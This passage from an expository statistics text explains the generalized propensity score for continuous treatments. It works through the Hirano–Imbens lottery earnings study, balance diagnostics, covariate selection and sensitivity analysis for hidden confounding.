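Now suppose an analyst can't observe the potential outcomes and has to use the score. The density of an exponential variable with rate x gives

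r(t, x) = x exp(−tx) and R = X exp(−TX)

**Conditioning.** By unconfoundedness, the mean recorded outcome among units with T = t and X = x is t + x exp(−tx), which is t + r(t, x). All the units with T = t and R = r have x exp(−tx) = r, even if they have different values of x. Their mean outcome is therefore

β(t, r) = t + r

**Averaging.** Replacing r with each unit's score at t and averaging over the population gives

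E[β(t, r(t, X))] = t + E[X exp(−tX)] = t + 1/(1 + t)²

This is μ(t), in agreement with the second theorem. The average score at t, here 1/(1 + t)², is the density of T at t in the whole population, since averaging the conditional densities over the covariates gives the marginal density.

The table compares the true curve with two wrong ones.

| t | True curve μ(t) | Unadjusted curve | β averaged over R | True slope of μ |
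|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.18 | 0.75 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.11 | 2.14 | 2.50 | 0.93 |

The unadjusted curve averages over the units that actually have T = t. By Bayes' rule, the density of X among them is proportional to x exp(−tx) × exp(−x), and dividing by the density of T at t makes it (1 + t)² x exp(−(1 + t)x). The mean outcome is then

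E[Y | T = t] = t + (1 + t)² ∫ x² exp(−(1 + 2t)x) dx = t + 2(1 + t)²/(1 + 2t)³

At t = 0 the unadjusted curve equals 2, twice the true value, because the expected outcome there is X, and units with T close to zero have an average X of 2, compared with 1 in the whole population. The curve is also too high at every other value of t, because units with a high score at t are the most likely to have that value and, in this example, also have the highest expected outcomes there.

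Averaging β over the received score gives t + E[R]. For a unit with covariate X, the product TX is exponential with mean 1, so exp(−TX) is uniform between 0 and 1, with mean 0.5. Then E[R] = E[X]/2 = 0.5, which gives the straight line t + 0.5. This line is too low for t below about 0.41 and too high above that, and it misses the true curve's initial fall. The error comes from using the same average score at every t, when the correct average score falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0.11 at t = 2.

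A third mistake is to read the slope of β in t as an effect. With r held constant, β(t, r) = t + r has slope 1 in t. The true curve has slope 1 − 2/(1 + t)³, which is −1 at t = 0, so the two slopes have opposite signs there.

For example, the units with score r = 0.3 at t = 0 are those with X = 0.3, while at t = 1 they are those with X close to 0.49 or 1.78. With r fixed at 0.3, β rises from 0.3 to 1.3 between these two values of t, but the two values of β are for different units. If the units with X = 0.3 went from t = 0 to t = 1, their expected outcome would rise by 0.92. For those with X = 1.78 it would fall by 0.48, and the population average would rise by only 0.25. Hirano and Imbens caution that the slope of β in t does not represent the average effect for any particular subpopulation. Here that slope is 1, but a unit's expected outcome changes with t at the rate 1 − X² exp(−tX), which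 is below 1 for every unit.

With a single covariate, the score doesn't save any work. *Estimating Average Dose Response Functions Using the R Package causaldrf* (Galagate and Schafer, 2022) uses a version with two independent covariates, X₁ and X₂, each exponential with mean 1. The sum X₁ + X₂ replaces X in both the rate of T and the expected outcome. The regression function is still β(t, r) = t + r, so the conditioning step doesn't change. But the scores have a different distribution, so the averaging step gives μ(t) = t + 2/(1 + t)³. With more covariates in the sum, the conditioning step would still involve two variables, t and r.

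### As many scores as feature values

Hirano and Imbens remark that their method uses as many propensity scores as there are levels of the treatment, but never more than one at a time. To find μ(14), an analyst needs every unit's score at 14 milligrams. To find μ(18), she needs every unit's score at 18 milligrams, and these scores group the units differently.

To make the feature independent of the potential outcomes across all values, an analyst generally has to condition on a whole family of scores, as Zhao and colleagues explain. Conditioning on R alone, or on the score at one particular value, doesn't guarantee this independence. Suppose a drug comes in three doses. A patient's chances of receiving them add up to 1, so two of the chances can vary freely, and one number can't record both. A continuous dose has infinitely many values, and its density can take a different shape for each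 kind of patient.

Rosenbaum and Rubin's score divides the population into groups within which one can compare treatments. Imbens's main insight was that an average response curve requires less. For μ(t), it is enough to have groups within which one can estimate the mean of Y(t), and the groups for μ(s) can be different. Each average still covers the whole population, so μ(t) − μ(s) is a causal effect even though β(t, r) − β(s, r) is not.

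The same reasoning applies to matching. To estimate what would have happened to patient A at 18 milligrams, where her score is 0.013, an analyst should look for someone who received about 18 milligrams and had a received score of about 0.013. Patient B received the right dose, but her received score of 0.100 makes her a poor match. Wu and colleagues match on the exposure and the score together to fill in an outcome for every unit at every exposure level, then average the filled-in outcomes at each level. Matching replaces the regression for β, so the analyst doesn't have to choose the regression's shape, but she does have to choose how wide an interval of exposures to search and how much weight to give to closeness in exposure and in score.

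Each unit can have a single score if the conditional distribution of the feature has a simple enough form. *Causal Inference With General Treatment Regimes* (Imai and van Dyk, 2004) generalizes the propensity score to the entire conditional density, called the propensity function, and assumes that this density depends on the covariates only through a parameter θ(X) with few components. If doses are normal with a constant standard deviation, θ is the mean of a patient's dose distribution, which is 10 for patient A and 18 for patient B. Patients with the same θ have the same score at every dose. Among them, the dose is independent of the covariates and, under unconfoundedness, of each potential outcome. An analyst can therefore group patients by θ and compare different doses within a group, which the generalized propensity score does not allow.

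This convenience depends on the assumed form. If the spread of doses also varies with the covariates, θ needs a second component. For a feature with several unordered categories and no further structure, θ is the full list of Imbens's scores. Choi and colleagues look for a low-dimensional summary z(X) with the same property, that T is independent of X given z(X). They estimate it with a flexible method that doesn't require specifying a family of distributions. Their summary can also have several components, and the method helps only if a low-dimensional summary exists.

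### When the feature is unrelated to the covariates

In Hirano and Imbens's second artificial example, T is independent of X, as in a randomized experiment, so no adjustment is necessary. For each t, the score r(t, x) is then the same for every unit and equals the marginal density f(t). The received score R = f(T) depends only on T, so units with the same feature value always have the same received score. The regression function β(t, r) is therefore not unique, because the data don't determine its value when r differs from f(t). This looks like a problem for the method.

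For instance, let T be exponential with mean 1 and let the true curve be μ(t) = t. Every unit with T = t has the received score exp(−t). These three functions all fit the data perfectly:

β(t, r) = t

β(t, r) = −ln r

β(t, r) = t + 5(r − exp(−t))

They disagree almost everywhere else. At t = 0 and r = 0.5, for example, they give 0, 0.69 and −2.5. In a regression, this ambiguity appears as collinearity between the feature and the score, which may make the coefficients on the score unstable or statistically insignificant.

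The curve is still unique. The averaging step evaluates β at each unit's score at t, which is exp(−t) for everyone, and all three functions equal t there. Hirano and Imbens prove in general that when T is independent of X, any function that fits the data must satisfy β(t, f(t)) = E[Y | T = t], which equals μ(t) under weak unconfoundedness.

An analyst who averaged over the received scores would lose this protection. The mean of R is 0.5 here, so the third function would give t + 5(0.5 − exp(−t)), which is −2.5 at t = 0, where the true value is 0. The first function would still give the right curve, but the analyst would have no basis in the data for choosing it over the third.

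## Fitting the score and checking balance in the lottery study

Hirano and Imbens applied the two-step method to 237 people who won a major prize in the Massachusetts Megabucks lottery in the mid-1980s. The feature T is the yearly prize payment in thousands of dollars, and the outcome Y is the winner's labour earnings six years later. The slope of the curve shows how much earnings fall for each extra dollar of unearned income. Although the lottery draws its winners at random, people with large prizes in this sample differed from people with small ones, so the unadjusted curve may be wrong.

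### Why a random prize was related to covariates

The data come from a postal survey sent to 802 winners of lottery prizes paid in yearly instalments over 20 years, described in *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* (Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote, 2001). Of these winners, 339 (42%) replied. The sample is the 237 who also answered the questions about their lives before the win and released their Social Security earnings records. The researchers knew every winner's prize, even for those who never replied, and found that the response rate fell as the prize rose (t = −3.5).

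Selective response can make prize size correlate with characteristics that had no influence on the draw. Suppose 100 men and 100 women win small prizes, and 100 men and 100 women win large ones. Half of each group replies, except that only a quarter of the women with large prizes do. Men then make up half of the respondents with small prizes but two-thirds of those with large prizes. In the real sample, men were 58% of all winners and 84% of the 43 who received at least $100,000 a year. Those 43 had also earned more before they won. Imbens and colleagues tested 21 pre-lottery variables jointly and found that they clearly predicted the size of the prize (p < 0.001).

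People also bought different numbers of tickets, which affected their chance of winning. Imbens and colleagues argue that this does not bias comparisons among winners, so non-response is the main concern.

Hirano and Imbens therefore assume unconfoundedness among the respondents, given thirteen covariates: age, sex, years of high school, years of college, tickets bought, whether the person was working, the year of the win, and earnings in each of the six years before it.

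### Modelling the prize

Yearly prizes ranged from about $1,100 to $485,000, with a median of $32,000 and a mean of $55,000. A normal distribution fits such lopsided data badly, so Hirano and Imbens took logarithms. This reduced the skewness from 2.9 to −0.02, where a symmetric distribution has 0. They then fitted a linear regression with normal errors:

log T | X ~ N(m(X), σ²), with m(X) = b₀ + b₁X

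The regression gives each person a predicted log prize m(x), and the score follows from the normal density:

r(t, x) = exp(−(log t − m(x))² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

Bia and Mattei (2008), in *A Stata package for the estimation of the dose–response function*, refitted this model and published the full output. Their estimate of σ is 0.886. With the other covariates equal, predicted prizes are about 55% higher for men than for women, and 16% higher for someone ten years older. None of the other eleven coefficients differs significantly from zero. Together the covariates explain about 14% of the variance in the log prize, so the confounding is mild by the standards of observational data. A test of the residuals gave no evidence against normality (p = 0.52).

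To see what the fitted model produces, take one person with a predicted prize of about $20,000 (m = 3) and another with about $55,000 (m = 4):

| Predicted prize | Score at $14,000 | Score at $32,000 | Score at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| $55,000 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

These are densities of the log prize, which group people at any one prize in the same way as densities of the prize itself.

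### The balance check

Hirano and Imbens next checked whether the fitted scores balance the covariates at a given prize. Exact matches on a continuous prize and a continuous score are too rare for a direct test, so they used intervals for both. For the smallest prizes, the check runs as follows:

1. Divide the prizes into three intervals: up to $23,000 (79 people), $23,000 to $80,000 (106 people) and above $80,000 (52 people).
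2. Compute all 237 people's scores at $14,000, the median prize in the lowest interval.
3. Sort everyone into five blocks by this score, with the boundaries chosen so that each block contains about a fifth of the small-prize winners.
4. Within each block, subtract the mean age of the people with larger prizes from the mean age of the people with small prizes.
5. Average the five differences, weighting each by the number of people in the block.

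| Score at $14,000 | People with small prizes | People with larger prizes | Age difference in years (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06–0.21 | 16 | 68 | −5.5 (2.2) |
| 0.21–0.28 | 16 | 23 | −3.2 (5.3) |
| 0.28–0.34 | 15 | 38 | 8.2 (4.4) |
| 0.34–0.39 | 16 | 20 | 4.7 (3.0) |
| 0.39–0.45 | 16 | 9 | 0.4 (4.0) |

The blocks contain 84, 39, 53, 36 and 25 people, so the weighted average is

(84 × (−5.5) + 39 × (−3.2) + 53 × 8.2 + 36 × 4.7 + 25 × 0.4) / 237 = 0.1 years

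Before the adjustment, small-prize winners were 3.1 years younger than the rest, with a t-statistic of −1.7. Afterwards the t-statistic is 0.1.

Thirteen covariates and three prize intervals give 39 such tests. Hirano and Imbens report in one passage that 14 of the unadjusted t-statistics exceed 1.96 in absolute value, and in another that 16 do. Their table shows 16 values of 2.0 or more, but three are printed as exactly 2.0 and may have been rounded up from below 1.96, so the true count is between 13 and 16. After the adjustment, two exceed 1.96, about as many as chance alone would produce in 39 independent tests at the 5% level.

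The two remaining imbalances are in earnings five and six years before the win, both in the group with the largest prizes. The adjustment hardly changed their t-statistics, which went from 2.4 and 2.3 to 2.1 and 2.2. This group covers prizes from $80,000 to $485,000, and the score at its median prize poorly approximates the score at either end.

Bia and Mattei repeated the check with the block boundaries at quintiles of the whole sample. The largest of their 39 t-statistics was 1.93, below the 1.96 threshold. Their standard errors were also larger. For the age comparison, theirs was 1.8 years, while Hirano and Imbens report 0.9. The five standard errors in the table above combine to about 1.65, which suggests that 0.9 is too small. A larger standard error makes the check easier to pass because it makes an imbalance harder to detect.

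### How a passed check can mislead

Balance should hold within every block, but the procedure averages the differences across blocks, so large ones can cancel out. This happens with age, where the average difference is only 0.1 years. In the lowest block, small-prize winners are 5.5 years younger than the others, which is significant on its own. The squares of the five t-statistics sum to 12.5, above the 5% threshold of 11.1 for five comparisons. A joint test would therefore have rejected balance on age, while the averaged test showed almost perfect balance. The imbalance may come from a wrong score model or from blocks too wide to hold the score constant.

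A t-statistic also depends on the sample size. Discarding half of the data would make most t-statistics smaller without making the groups more alike. Newer diagnostics for continuous features therefore use the standardized difference, which is the difference in means divided by the covariate's standard deviation instead of the standard error. They take the absolute value in each block before averaging, so that differences with opposite signs don't cancel.

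For age in the lottery data, the average absolute difference across the blocks, standardized by the overall standard deviation of 13.8 years, is about 0.32, compared with 0.22 before adjustment. This doesn't prove that the adjustment worsened the balance, because blocks with only 15 or 16 small-prize winners would average about 0.26 by chance alone. In simulations with 1,000 units and a correctly specified score model, the average was still roughly 0.15 to 0.20, so the usual cut-off of 0.1 for a feature with two values is too strict for this kind of check.

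Comparing one interval with all the others can hide imbalance too. If age rises steadily with the prize, people in the middle interval are older than those with smaller prizes and younger than those with larger ones, so the difference may disappear when those two groups are pooled. In the unadjusted lottery table, only one of the thirteen t-statistics for the middle interval reaches 2.0, compared with nine for the highest interval.

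Analysts can also check balance without intervals. The analyst weights the units by a function of the score that should make the feature unrelated to the covariates, then computes the weighted correlation between the feature and each covariate. Correlations below about 0.1 suggest little remaining confounding. Among 9,523 Canadian heart-attack patients, with blood creatinine as the feature, weighting lowered the largest of 32 correlations from 0.29 to 0.06. These correlations are easy to summarize, but they measure balance only for an analysis that uses the weights. They can also miss a curved relationship, such as a covariate that is high at both ends of the feature's range and low in the middle.

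All these diagnostics concern the score model. The outcome model can still have the wrong shape when every covariate is balanced.

### From scores to a curve

For the conditioning step, Hirano and Imbens regressed earnings six years after the win on the prize and the logarithm of the received score, with squares and an interaction. In thousands of dollars, the fitted function is

β(t, r) = 9.68 − 0.03t + 0.0004t² − 3.33 log r − 0.28(log r)² + 0.05t log r

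A joint test of the three terms that contain the score shows whether the covariates introduce any bias into the unadjusted curve.

For the averaging step, they used a grid of prizes from $10,000 to $100,000 in steps of $10,000.

The confidence intervals have to allow for two fitted models. An interval that treated the scores as known would leave out the error in estimating them. Hirano and Imbens used the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new samples:

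1. Draw a sample of the same size from the data at random, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all.
2. Refit the score model and recompute every score.
3. Refit the outcome model with the new scores.
4. Average over the new scores at each grid value to get a new curve, and record its slopes.
5. Repeat many times, and use the spread of the results to form the intervals.

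They ran 1,000 replications, and Bia and Mattei ran 100. The resulting 95% bands are pointwise, so they apply to one prize at a time and not to the whole curve. They measure sampling error under the chosen models, so a wrong functional form or a hidden confounder could put the true curve well outside them.

### The slope of earnings

Hirano and Imbens report the slope of the curve, which economists call the marginal propensity to earn out of unearned income. A slope of −0.10 means that one more dollar of yearly prize money lowers yearly earnings by ten cents.

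| Method | Slope at $10,000 | Slope at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity score, as reported | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Ordinary regression with covariates | −0.05 | −0.04 |

Every point on the curve averages over the same population, so the first row can only show how the response varies with the size of the prize. It does not support their interpretation that people with low earnings respond more strongly to extra income than people with high earnings.

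The first row has a more serious problem. When t changes, each person's score at t changes too, and the slope of μ(t) has to include both effects:

slope of μ(t) = average of [ ∂β/∂t + (∂β/∂log r) × (∂log r/∂t) ]

The first term alone, calculated from the published coefficients, is about −0.12 at $10,000 and −0.03 at $100,000, which matches the reported slopes to within rounding. Adding the second term gives slopes of roughly −0.39 and −0.06, and rounding in the coefficients can't explain the difference. The reported slopes therefore appear to be derivatives of β with the score held fixed, which Hirano and Imbens themselves warn against reading as effects.

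The second term matters most at small prizes. Most people's predicted prize is well above $10,000, so their score rises as t increases from there, and the outcome model associates a higher score with lower earnings. The recalculated curve falls from about $14,000 in earnings at a prize of $10,000 to about $7,000 at a prize of $100,000, an average of seven cents per dollar of prize money. It is still steepest at small prizes, but its slope there is very uncertain. For example, the coefficient on the log score is −3.33 with a standard error of 3.41. The published confidence bands are for the reported slopes, so they don't apply to the recalculated ones.

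Other analyses of the survey support an average response of similar size. Imbens and colleagues included people who had won only small one-off prizes and measured earnings over the six years after the win. Their linear fit had a slope of −0.05, while their quadratic fit had a slope of −0.11 at a prize of zero and −0.10 at $32,000. *Augmented Minimax Linear Estimation* (2017), which allows the effect to differ between people, estimates an average reduction of roughly ten cents per dollar. The lottery data provide good evidence that prizes reduce earnings, but much weaker evidence about how the slope changes with the size of the prize.

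### Differences the survey did not record

The balance check covers only the thirteen covariates in the score model, so it gives no assurance about an unrecorded one, such as ambition. A placebo test offers some indirect evidence. The analyst chooses an outcome from before the win, such as earnings in the previous year, removes it from the covariates and estimates the "effect" of the prize on it. The true effect is zero, so a clearly non-zero estimate suggests confounding. The placebo outcome resembles an unrecorded covariate in that the adjustment leaves it out.

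*The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) combines four tests of this kind on the lottery data and finds no significant association between the prize and earlier earnings (p = 0.135). The same approach gives p < 0.001 on a well-known job-training dataset that compares trainees with people from general surveys. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, also find strong support for unconfoundedness in the lottery data. They credit the six years of earlier earnings, which probably capture much of what determines later earnings and are similar enough to the outcome to make convincing placebos. But they describe unconfoundedness as fundamentally untestable.

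One can also ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result away. *Fisher's Randomization Test for Causality with General Types of Treatments* (2025) extends Hirano and Imbens's score model to people without a major prize by first modelling whether someone won one. It then repeatedly simulates new prizes from the fitted model to see how often chance would produce an association with earnings as strong as the real one. Assuming no hidden confounding, the test rejects "no effect" at the 5% level in the year of the win and in each of the next six years.

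The analysis next adds an unrecorded variable that influences both the prize and earnings, and increases its strength until the result is no longer significant. The strength needed rises over the first years after the win and then falls. The effect on earnings in the sixth year, which Hirano and Imbens studied, is therefore easier to explain away than the effect a few years earlier.

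## Unconfoundedness and the choice of covariates

Hirano and Imbens's lottery analysis assumes that, among winners with the same values of thirteen covariates, the size of the prize is unrelated to what each person would have earned at any given prize. We cannot confirm this assumption, called unconfoundedness, from the recorded data. Justifying it requires knowing how the feature got its values and which variables cause which. We need the same knowledge to choose the covariates in X, because adjusting for the wrong ones can create bias.

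### Weak and joint unconfoundedness

The generalized propensity score needs only the weak version of the assumption:

Y(t) ⊥ T | X, for each t

Rosenbaum and Rubin's joint version concerns each unit's whole response curve:

{Y(t) for all t} ⊥ T | X

*A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (2025) describes the weak version of unconfoundedness as pairwise independence. *Kernel Methods for Causal Functions* (Singh, Xu and Gretton, 2020) assumes the joint version, but both versions lead to the same formula for μ(t).

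Weak unconfoundedness can hold when joint unconfoundedness fails, as a contrived example shows. Suppose a quarter of patients would survive with or without a drug, a quarter would die either way, a quarter would survive only with it, and a quarter only without it. A doctor somehow gives the drug to exactly those patients for whom it makes a difference. In both the treated and untreated groups, the survival rate would be 50% with the drug and 50% without it, so weak unconfoundedness holds and the raw survival rates are the correct averages. Joint unconfoundedness fails because the drug would change the outcome of every treated patient and of no untreated one.

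Real processes seldom work like this. The weak version's advantage is mathematical, in that it still holds after conditioning on a single score. If a feature has k values, an analyst generally has to condition on k − 1 scores to preserve the joint version, according to *Propensity Score Matching and Subclassification in Observational Studies with Multi-level Treatments* (2015). Imbens's original condition is weaker still and requires only that Y(t) be independent of whether T equals t (*The State of Applied Econometrics*).

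### Why the data cannot test it

Unconfoundedness implies that units with T = t and similar units with other values of T have the same distribution of Y(t). The data contain Y(t) only for units with T = t, so we cannot compare the two distributions. For this reason, Wu and colleagues call even their weaker, local version of the assumption unverifiable.

Junzhe Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding*, gives two systems that produce identical data but opposite response curves. In both, a hidden variable U follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and T = −U/2. It is easy to add a third system in which T has the same distribution but there is no hidden variable:

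| System | Outcome | True curve μ(t) | Change from t = 0 to t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Y = −T² + U² | 1 − t² | −1 |
| B | Y = T² + U²/2 | t² + 0.5 | +1 |
| C | Y = 3T² | 3t² | +3 |

In systems A and B, U² equals 4T², so the recorded outcome is 3T² in A, B and C. An analyst with unlimited data on T and Y could not tell the systems apart. Unconfoundedness holds only in C, and assuming it in A would reverse the direction of the estimated effect.

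A balance check doesn't reveal an omitted confounder, because it uses neither the outcome nor any unrecorded variable. In the earlier hospital analysis that left out age, the score balances severity perfectly. Yet among severe cases, 62% of the high-dose patients are old, compared with 29% of the low-dose patients, so a useless drug appears to add two days.

Randomized trials sometimes reveal such errors. Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025) describe an example in *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments*. Observational studies raised concerns that nifedipine and similar drugs might cause heart attacks, but doctors prescribed these drugs for high blood pressure, which is itself a risk factor for heart attacks. About a decade later, trials found nifedipine safe.

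### What each kind of covariate does

Whether adjusting for every recorded covariate helps depends on how each one relates to the feature and the outcome. In the table, the noise terms and the variables that nothing else causes are all independent with variance 1. The last two columns give the slope of Y on T in a linear regression with unlimited data.

| Kind of covariate | How the variables arise | True effect of T | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
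|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause C | T = C + noise, Y = T + C + noise | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Cause of the outcome only, W | Y = T + W + noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cause of the feature only, Z | T = Z + noise, Y = T + noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Consequence of the feature, M | M = T + noise, Y = T + 2M + noise | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Common effect K | Y is unrelated to T, K = T + Y + noise | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

**Common causes** are the confounders that adjustment is meant to deal with. Here C makes the unadjusted slope too steep, and adjustment corrects it.

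**Covariates that affect only the outcome** create no bias, but adjusting for them improves precision. Here W accounts for half of the variation in Y that T does not explain, and including W in a regression cuts the standard error of the slope by 29%. Such a covariate doesn't affect the true propensity score, so the gain comes mainly from including it in the outcome model.

**Causes of the feature only** are called instruments. Adjusting for one reduces precision because it removes the variation in T that comes from Z. In this example, the standard error rises by 41%. Adjusting for an instrument also increases the bias from any hidden confounding. Suppose T = Z + U + noise and Y = T + U + noise, with U unrecorded. The true slope is 1, but the estimate is 1.33 without adjustment for Z and 1.5 with it. The variation that Z produces in T is unrelated to U, so removing it leaves a larger share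 that is related to U. Instruments are tempting to include because they improve the score model's predictions.

**Mediators** are consequences of the feature that in turn affect the outcome. If M = T + noise and Y = T + 2M + noise, raising T by one unit raises Y by 3 in total, 1 directly and 2 through M. Adjusting for M compares units with the same M, which removes the effect through M and leaves a slope of 1. Unconfoundedness holds without M but fails given M, because among units with equal M, those with a higher T must have had lower noise in M, so their potential outcomes are lower at every value of t. Adjusting for M therefore gives the wrong total effect even when the score model is correct and balances M perfectly.

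The slope of 1 is the direct effect of T, but adjusting for a mediator doesn't always recover even that. If each unit of a hidden variable V raises M and Y by one unit, the direct effect is still 1, but the adjusted slope is 0.5.

**Common effects** of the feature and the outcome are called colliders. T and Y are unrelated in the last row of the table, but among units with the same K, those with a high T tend to have a low Y, because the two must add up to about the same total. Adjusting for K therefore produces a spurious negative effect. An analyst who studies only units with a particular value of K makes the same mistake, even if no model includes K.

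Using only covariates from before the feature took its value rules out mediators and common effects of this kind, but not every collider. Suppose hidden variables A and B are independent, T = A + noise, Y = B + noise, and an earlier covariate is the sum A + B. T has no effect on Y, and the unadjusted slope is correctly zero, but adjusting for the sum changes it to −0.33.

### One list cannot suit every feature

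To explain a predictive model, an analyst may take each input in turn as the feature of interest and adjust for all the others. The mediator example shows the difficulty, since T and M are both inputs and both affect Y:

| Feature of interest | True total effect | Adjusting for the other input | Adjusting for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| M | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

M is a consequence of T, so the analysis of T has to leave M out. T is a common cause of M and Y, so the analysis of M has to include T. Adjusting for all the other inputs therefore gives the right answer for M and the wrong one for T, and adjusting for nothing does the reverse. The simulated salaries used earlier to compare direct and total effects have the same structure, with school funding mediating the effect of parental income and parental income confounding the effect of school funding.

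Adjusting for all the other inputs can give a feature's total effect only if the feature doesn't influence any of them. The curves are also not comparable across features, because some show total effects and others only direct effects. Ranking features by the height of their curves would put M above T here, although T has the larger total effect.

An algorithm also can't reliably tell from the data alone which inputs are confounders. If all the variables in the example are normally distributed, the data would have the same distribution if M came first and T = M/2 + noise, with a noise variance of one half. M would then be a confounder, and the adjusted slope of 1 would be the correct total effect of T. Automatic covariate selection has the same problem because it works from associations. Each feature needs its own list of covariates, based on when the variables took their values and what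 could have influenced them.

### How a bound on hidden confounding gives a band

Even a well-chosen list of covariates may miss a common cause. Sensitivity analysis estimates how much a missing common cause could matter. Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen trace the idea to a 1959 paper by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues on smoking and lung cancer. To explain the association, a hidden confounder would have had to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which seemed implausible.

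For a continuous feature, the analyst can limit how far a hidden variable U changes the propensity score. Jesson, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analyses for Causal-Effect Estimates of Continuous-Valued Interventions*, use a model with a single constant Λ:

1/Λ ≤ f(t | x, u) / f(t | x) ≤ Λ

If the covariates and U together include all the common causes, then

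E[Y(t) | X = x] = E[wY | T = t, X = x], where w = f(t | x) / f(t | x, U)

Units whose hidden variable U made the value t especially likely are too common among the units with T = t, and the weight w corrects for this. We cannot compute the weights without U, but they average 1 and each lies between 1/Λ and Λ, which is enough to bound the answer.

Suppose a third of the patients with certain covariates and a dose of t stayed 6 days, a third 9 days and a third 15 days. The ordinary estimate is the mean, 10 days. With Λ = 2, the highest possible answer gives the longest stays a weight of 2 and the others a weight of one half:

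(2 × 15 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6) / 3 = 12.5 days

Giving the shortest stays a weight of 2 instead produces the lowest possible answer, 8 days. Averaging these limits over all kinds of patient gives a lower and an upper limit for μ(t), and repeating this at every dose turns the curve into a band. Setting Λ = 1 assumes unconfoundedness, so the band then has no width. In simulations, *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) finds that the band contains the true effect as long as the analyst's bound is at least as large as the real one. The band doesn't account for sampling error, so confidence intervals for its edges extend beyond it.

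A single constant bound is often unrealistic for a continuous feature. If a hidden trait shifts the centre of a normal dose distribution, the ratio of the densities with and without the shift has no upper limit in the tails. Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen therefore let the bound depend on how far apart two feature values are. In their application, U can change the relative chance of having the values t and t′ by at most a factor of λ^|t − t′|. Units with values close to t then give fairly tight limits on Y(t), and the limits loosen with distance.

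They apply this to second-hand smoke and blood lead in 6,616 American children, using cotinine, a product of nicotine, to measure exposure. The covariates are age, sex, family income relative to the poverty line and the number of rooms at home. The type of school and the source of drinking water are plausible hidden confounders. If unconfoundedness holds, blood lead rises steadily with cotinine. With λ set to 2 or 5, the band stays close to the curve at low exposures and widens at high ones.

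### How much confounding would overturn a result

Jeffrey Zhang (2025), in *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect*, uses the same kind of bound for the average slope, which is the effect of a very small increase in everyone's feature value. The parameter γ is the logarithm of λ. For a yes-or-no outcome the limits have a simple form:

estimated slope ± γ × E[min(p, 1 − p)]

Here p is the probability of the outcome given the feature and the covariates. Hidden confounding can bias the estimated response curve most when p is near one half, because the outcome then varies most among units with the same feature value and covariates.

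The example concerns 5,219 young Americans. The feature is the logarithm of household income when they were 12 to 17, and the outcome is whether they had enrolled in college by age 21. After adjustment for race, gender, parents' education and wealth, the estimated slope is 0.108, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.075 to 0.141. On this estimate, doubling income would raise enrolment by about 7.5 percentage points. The lower limit for the slope reaches zero at γ = 0.323, and its confidence limit does so at γ = 0.222.

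At the threshold γ = 0.323, a hidden variable could change a family's relative chance of having one income rather than half that income by up to 25%. At γ = 0.222, the maximum change is 17%. Ability or place of residence could plausibly matter that much, so the result is not very robust. However, this is a worst case, because the calculation places no limit on how strongly the hidden variable affects enrolment.

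Analysts can use the recorded covariates to judge how strong a hidden confounder could plausibly be. In an air-pollution study, *Multivariate incremental effects for continuous treatments* (2026) considers a hidden confounder related to exposure and health as strongly as the strongest recorded covariate. The estimated benefits of reducing sulphate or ammonium remain under this assumption, but those of larger reductions in nitrate do not. Such a benchmark is only a guide, because a hidden confounder could be stronger than any recorded covariate.

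Junzhe Zhang's bounds replace the limit on the score ratio with two limits on smoothness. The analyst assumes that a group's mean outcome changes by at most L for each unit change in the feature. She also assumes that groups who received different values differ by at most C per unit in their mean potential outcomes. The data give the mean of Y(s) for people who actually received s. To bound the mean of Y(t) for people who received t′, she starts from that known mean and allows for both changes:

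mean of Y(t) given T = t′ ≤ E[Y | T = s] + L|t − s| + C|t′ − s|

Every starting point s gives a valid upper limit, and the smallest of these limits is the best. In system A above, with U cut off at ±4, L = 4 and C = 8, consider t = −1 for people who received t′ = 1. The limit is 11 from s = 1 and 19 from s = −1, but 10.67 from s = 2/3. An earlier method used only s = 1 and s = −1. In 500 simulated systems, searching over all starting points reduced the average width of the bounds from 13.8% to 11.2% of the outcome's range. In simulations based on a large stroke trial, the gain was only about 1%. The bounds from both methods always contained the true value, but the analyst has to choose L and C in advance and cannot confirm from the data that they are large enough.

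### Dividing the bias among recorded covariates

*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the bias in an unadjusted comparison comes from each recorded covariate, for features with two values. The method treats the estimate that adjusts for every recorded covariate as correct, and defines the bias from adjusting for a smaller set as the difference between the two estimates. A covariate's share is the average reduction in bias when it is added to the set, taken over every order in which the covariates could be added. This average is a Shapley value, which comes from a game theory rule for dividing a total among contributors.

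In the hospital example with severity and age, the true effect of the high dose is zero, so each estimated effect is pure bias:

| Covariates in the adjustment | Bias in days |
|---|---|
| None | 7.8 |
| Severity | 2.0 |
| Age | 6.6 |
| Both | 0 |

Adding severity removes 5.8 days of bias if it is added first and 6.6 if it is added second, an average of 6.2. Adding age removes 1.2 days if it is added first and 2.0 if it is added second, an average of 1.6. The two averages add up to the total bias of 7.8 days.

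Ordinary importance scores would not show which covariates to adjust for. An instrument can be the best predictor of the feature, and a variable that affects only the outcome can be the best predictor of the outcome, but neither produces confounding. Conversely, if the feature depends only on one noisy measurement of an underlying trait and the outcome only on another, a precise measurement of the trait may receive no importance in a model of either the feature or the outcome, even though adjusting for it would remove the bias.

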